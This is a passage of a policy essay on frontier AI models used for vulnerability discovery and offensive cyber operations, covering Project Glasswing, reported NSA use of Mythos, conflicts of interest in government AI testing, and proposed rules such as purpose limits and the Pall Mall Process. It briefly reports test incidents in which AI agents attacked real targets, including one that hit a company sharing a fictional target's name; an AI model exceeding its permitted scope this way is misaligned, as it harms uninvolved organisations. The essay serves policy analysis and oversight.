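The early results favour this approach. In about a month, Glasswing's first partners found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. The partners are mostly searching their own software, so the organisation that learns of a flaw can usually repair it.

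The programme's small size is a weakness. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. By June it had announced about 200 partners, at most 0.1% of that number. A small water company may have to wait for a supplier to find its problems.

Vetting also does more to control who receives access than what happens to the results. New partners must meet Anthropic's security requirements, which should make theft less likely, but the June announcement does not specify whether they may share their findings with others. This matters for a partner such as NATO, because some of its member countries have offensive cyber forces.

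Access can also depend on governments. Finley (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, reports that the US order that shut down Mythos 5 in June was meant to keep foreign nationals from using it and another Anthropic model, Fable 5. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, writes that the government had lifted the restrictions by 30 June, but only approved American organisations regained access to Mythos 5. A foreign hospital that relied on the model could have lost access to it without doing anything wrong.

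### Wider access and the developers' responsibility

Hugging Face favours wider access. Its staff used an open-weight model to respond to the July attack. A victim can run such a model on its own machines without asking a provider for permission to analyse attack code. In an emergency, this is a considerable advantage over a programme that takes weeks to approve an applicant.

But attackers can use the same model, and nobody can remove their access after they misuse it. Anthropic said in May that no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of a model like Mythos. Providers could meet part of the need by approving incident responders in advance, including those at small organisations. This would not help a responder whose government had lost access, so open-weight models would still be a useful fallback.

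The AI Now Institute argues that the developers built the offensive ability deliberately. If so, a developer can't claim that it merely discovered a danger and is now guarding it. The public would also have reason to question the decision to train the model, as well as the choice of who may use it.

The evidence is mixed on whether developers intend their models to have offensive skills. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's hacking skill to general training in coding and reasoning. But CSIS notes that developers have also released models designed for cyber work, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, which it says could find flaws and use them in attacks. Even if the skill first appeared by accident, a company that builds an agent set-up to get the most out of it is acting deliberately.

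### Working with the government on operations

The Financial Times reported in June that the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos model for offensive cyber operations. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* reports that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working at the agency to adapt the model and support its use. It is unclear whether they take part in live operations. Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* notes that the story relies on unnamed people familiar with the arrangement, who said America's adversaries would use such models too.

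Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs told CPO Magazine that cleared contractors have always worked beside government operators, and that only the tool has changed. That is a fair point about contractors in general, but Anthropic, unlike most contractors, also runs a programme in which other companies use the same tool to search their own software for flaws. The reports do not say that the NSA received any findings from those companies. To reassure them, Anthropic would need to clearly separate the programme from its government work.

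The US government has also begun to involve private companies in operations more directly. In the summer of 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered a programme in which authorised companies would surveil and disrupt foreign cybercriminals under federal control. According to Theo Bearman in Just Security, the memorandum treats a criminal group as a permitted target unless intelligence agencies can clearly show that it is connected to a foreign government. It prohibits operations likely to kill or seriously injure people, but does not rule out the use of AI agents.

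Bearman accepts that governments will use AI in offensive operations and wants strict conditions. He proposes:

- testing each system in a realistic and highly secure cyber range;
- having senior officials certify it and notify Congress of their decision;
- monitoring it in real time and building in a way to stop it;
- keeping logs that nobody can alter;
- choosing only targets where the benefit clearly outweighs the risk;
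- punishing companies more severely for negligence or breach of contract; and
- reporting any operation that exceeds its limits.

The 2026 incidents are a good argument for these conditions. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company because it had the same name as a fictional target. A similar mistake in a real operation could damage a hospital's network or provoke a foreign government. An operational agent must also connect to other people's systems, so its operators could not rely on the isolation that would have prevented most of the testing failures.

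Bearman's first condition would bring testing and operations closer together. A cyber range can measure how dangerous a model is before its release or test whether an agent is ready to attack, so the same high score can be a warning or a qualification. If one institute ran both kinds of test, it might improve an agent set-up for operations and then describe the result as better safety measurement. Separate institutions could use similar ranges without this conflict.

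DeSombre Bernsen and Bratus recommend starting with a limited pilot against foreign ransomware operators and cryptocurrency scammers. They think private companies can respond faster than the government when criminals make mistakes, such as leaving a server badly configured. Participants in their October 2025 roundtable said AI had not yet made public leaps in developing exploits, but that assessment is now out of date. Their case for a pilot depends mostly on responding quickly to criminals' mistakes, so it doesn't require access to exploits from safety tests.

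### Government testers and security agencies

A government tester may share findings with intelligence staff during ordinary co-operation. AISI built its harder cyber ranges in consultation with GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre. After GPT-6 Astra solved the hardest of them, the centre's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, urged organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours and disconnect systems they couldn't protect. Infosecurity Magazine reports that he also warned against treating the result as proof that AI can break into any well-protected organisation.

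This is a defensive use of a test result, and it didn't require the centre to pass an exploit to GCHQ's operators. Ending the collaboration would also have drawbacks, because AISI needed the centre's help to make its environment safe, and experienced defenders can make a range more realistic. Restricting which findings AISI may pass on, and for what purpose, would make more sense than stopping the two bodies from working together.

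In the US, the NSA has several potentially conflicting roles. It decides which models have enough cyber capability for special government testing, runs the secretariat for equities reviews and helped write the advice on containing test agents. If the Financial Times is right, the agency also uses Mythos in attacks. An agency with all these roles could use what it learns from a developer's safety test to improve its own operations without any outsider noticing.

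Finley reports that in 2026 Anthropic and US intelligence agencies used Mythos, through Project Glasswing, to look for weaknesses in classified government systems. Senator Mark Warner had said the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems". An unnamed official said it found some vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them as quickly.

The agencies had good reason to test their own defences. But their staff may also have learned how to run the model effectively against well-protected networks, and some foreign governments probably use similar software. What the staff learned is much harder to restrict than the copying of files.

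Some experts want closer links between the federal government and frontier AI labs. Kertai and Castro (2026), in *Federal Government Should Partner With Frontier AI Labs on Cybersecurity Defense*, call for joint test environments and a system that gives agencies early information about new AI-enabled attacks. They want to protect critical infrastructure, and also propose a $500 million federal fund for finding and repairing vulnerabilities. A restriction on offensive use would be compatible with that plan, because agencies could receive only the information they need for defence.

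More civilian expertise would make such a restriction easier to keep. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable worried that CAISI lacked the staff and resources to assess advanced AI for the rest of government. If CAISI has to borrow specialists from the NSA, keeping its findings out of the NSA's other work will be harder.

### Possible rules for transfer

None of the organisations and experts above asks for a legal ban on using techniques from safety testing in operations. Bearman proposes conditions on use. The Dartmouth roundtable wants more co-operation with the government, as do Kertai and Castro. Several of the possible rules below come from related fields and have no known advocate in AI testing.

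A testing agreement could allow a tester to use exploits only for measurement, repair and defence with the system owner's consent. Any other use would require new permission from the developer. The Pall Mall Process (2025), a British and French initiative on commercial hacking tools, similarly recommends that export licences should name a specific user and a defined, lawful purpose. That recommendation applies to testing agreements only by analogy.

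A purpose limit requires few resources and could start immediately, but a government may refuse to accept it. The Decoder reports that the Pentagon classified Anthropic as a "supply chain risk" after the company tried to restrict the use of Claude for mass surveillance and autonomous drones. A small contractor would have much less power to resist. If a statute required the limit in every agreement, testers would not have to negotiate it themselves.

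A developer could bar people with access to undisclosed findings from working on offensive operations until the flaws are patched, much as banks often separate employees who advise on a company's takeover from those who trade its shares. This would be useful at Anthropic if its engineers do support the NSA. It would be expensive because few people have the necessary skills, and an informal conversation between the two groups could defeat it.

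A government could require an equities review before any agency kept secret a vulnerability found in a safety test. Government testers should report flaws directly to the maker by default, and an agency that wanted to delay a report would have to ask for a review and justify the delay. Findings should not all go to a review board, because its intelligence members would then learn about every flaw, and thousands of findings could overwhelm the board.

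The Pall Mall code suggests that states define who may buy, hold, sell or use commercial hacking tools. A licence for evaluation contractors could require secure storage and a record of each transfer. But brokers could still trade outside the system, and the Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts* explains that governments find them hard to regulate because so little is known about them. A broad licence requirement might therefore burden honest researchers more than the people who sell to abusive customers.

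A tester could delete working exploits once most users have installed a patch. It would be better to keep the transcripts longer, in restricted storage for a fixed period, because deleting everything immediately would remove evidence that auditors and investigators need. Deletion can't prevent a model from producing the exploit again, but it leaves less material for someone to steal or reuse.

| Rule | Origin of the idea | Main benefit | Main weakness |
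|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose limits | Analogy with Pall Mall's advice on exports | Makes a new use require new consent | A government may reject the limit |
| Separate staff | Analogy with banking | Keeps secret findings away from operators | Specialists are scarce, and people talk |
| Equities review | Extension of existing reviews | Makes an agency justify secrecy | Reveals a flaw to more agencies |
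| Licensing | Pall Mall code | Creates a record of who holds exploits | Brokers can avoid it |
| Deletion | Inference from the risk of theft and reuse | Leaves less to steal or reuse | Can destroy evidence |
| Conditions on operations | Bearman's proposal | Reduces damage from AI attacks | Does not remove the tester's conflict of interest |

Limiting the purposes for which findings may be used, and reporting them to the maker by default, would address the conflict of interest most directly and with fairly little burden. These rules allow the transfers that defenders need but require a clear decision before anyone uses a finding in an attack. Neither rule would work well unless outsiders could check compliance, so an environment audit should compare the tester's record of transfers with the permitted purposes.

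### The Pall Mall Process

An international commitment could discourage testers and brokers from moving to the country with the weakest rules. The Pall Mall Process, which began in 2024, has produced a voluntary code for states and separate guidelines for industry. The code asks states to set up a procedure for handling newly discovered vulnerabilities, provide independent oversight of hacking tools, protect those tools from accidental release, and reduce the risk that former government hackers will misuse their skills.

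Panagiotopoulos counted 27 countries that had signed the code by July 2026, while the UK government puts the number at "over 27". Even if every signatory had bought commercial hacking tools, roughly 70 of the estimated 100 buyers would not have signed.

Governments and other participants in the Pall Mall Process finalised its industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools on 11 November 2026, and the US signed on. Starks (2026), in *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process*, reports that under the guidelines companies should follow export rules, assess risks, use technical controls such as encryption and continuously check who can use their tools. A contractor that sold exploits from its evaluations would have reason to follow the guidelines, but they are voluntary.

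The process does not cover tools that governments develop themselves, so an exploit that AISI discovered would probably fall outside it, even if GCHQ later used the exploit. It is less clear whether the process covers a commercial model that company engineers adapt inside the NSA. To cover safety testing properly, a future version would have to apply to public and private testers, and to agent set-ups as well as finished hacking products.

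Some critics object to the approach as a whole. Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, a former UN special rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism, told Panagiotopoulos that the process "encourages, recognizes, and anticipates further spyware use". A conditional rule on transfers from safety testing would face the same criticism, because it would accept that some findings may eventually reach operators. This objection is the best argument for a ban. But many domestic transfers are already legal, so requiring permission would still be stricter than current law.

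Other critics mainly want stronger obligations. Natalia Krapiva of the digital rights group Access Now says civil society groups had asked for compulsory kill switches and stricter checks on customers. Gayatri Khandhadai of the Business and Human Rights Centre wants governments to attach binding conditions to what they buy. Governments could do this for AI evaluations without waiting for an international treaty, by requiring every publicly funded contractor to report vulnerabilities to the maker of the affected product and not to sell them.

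Governments would then need a way to show one another that they had kept their promises. Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center, a think tank, told Starks that countries are taking steps at home but have no clear and coherent way to track them. Governments could start by publishing how many vulnerabilities their AI testers found, how many they reported to the makers and how many they passed to intelligence or military bodies. These totals would not reveal any exploit, but outsiders would still need a way to check them.
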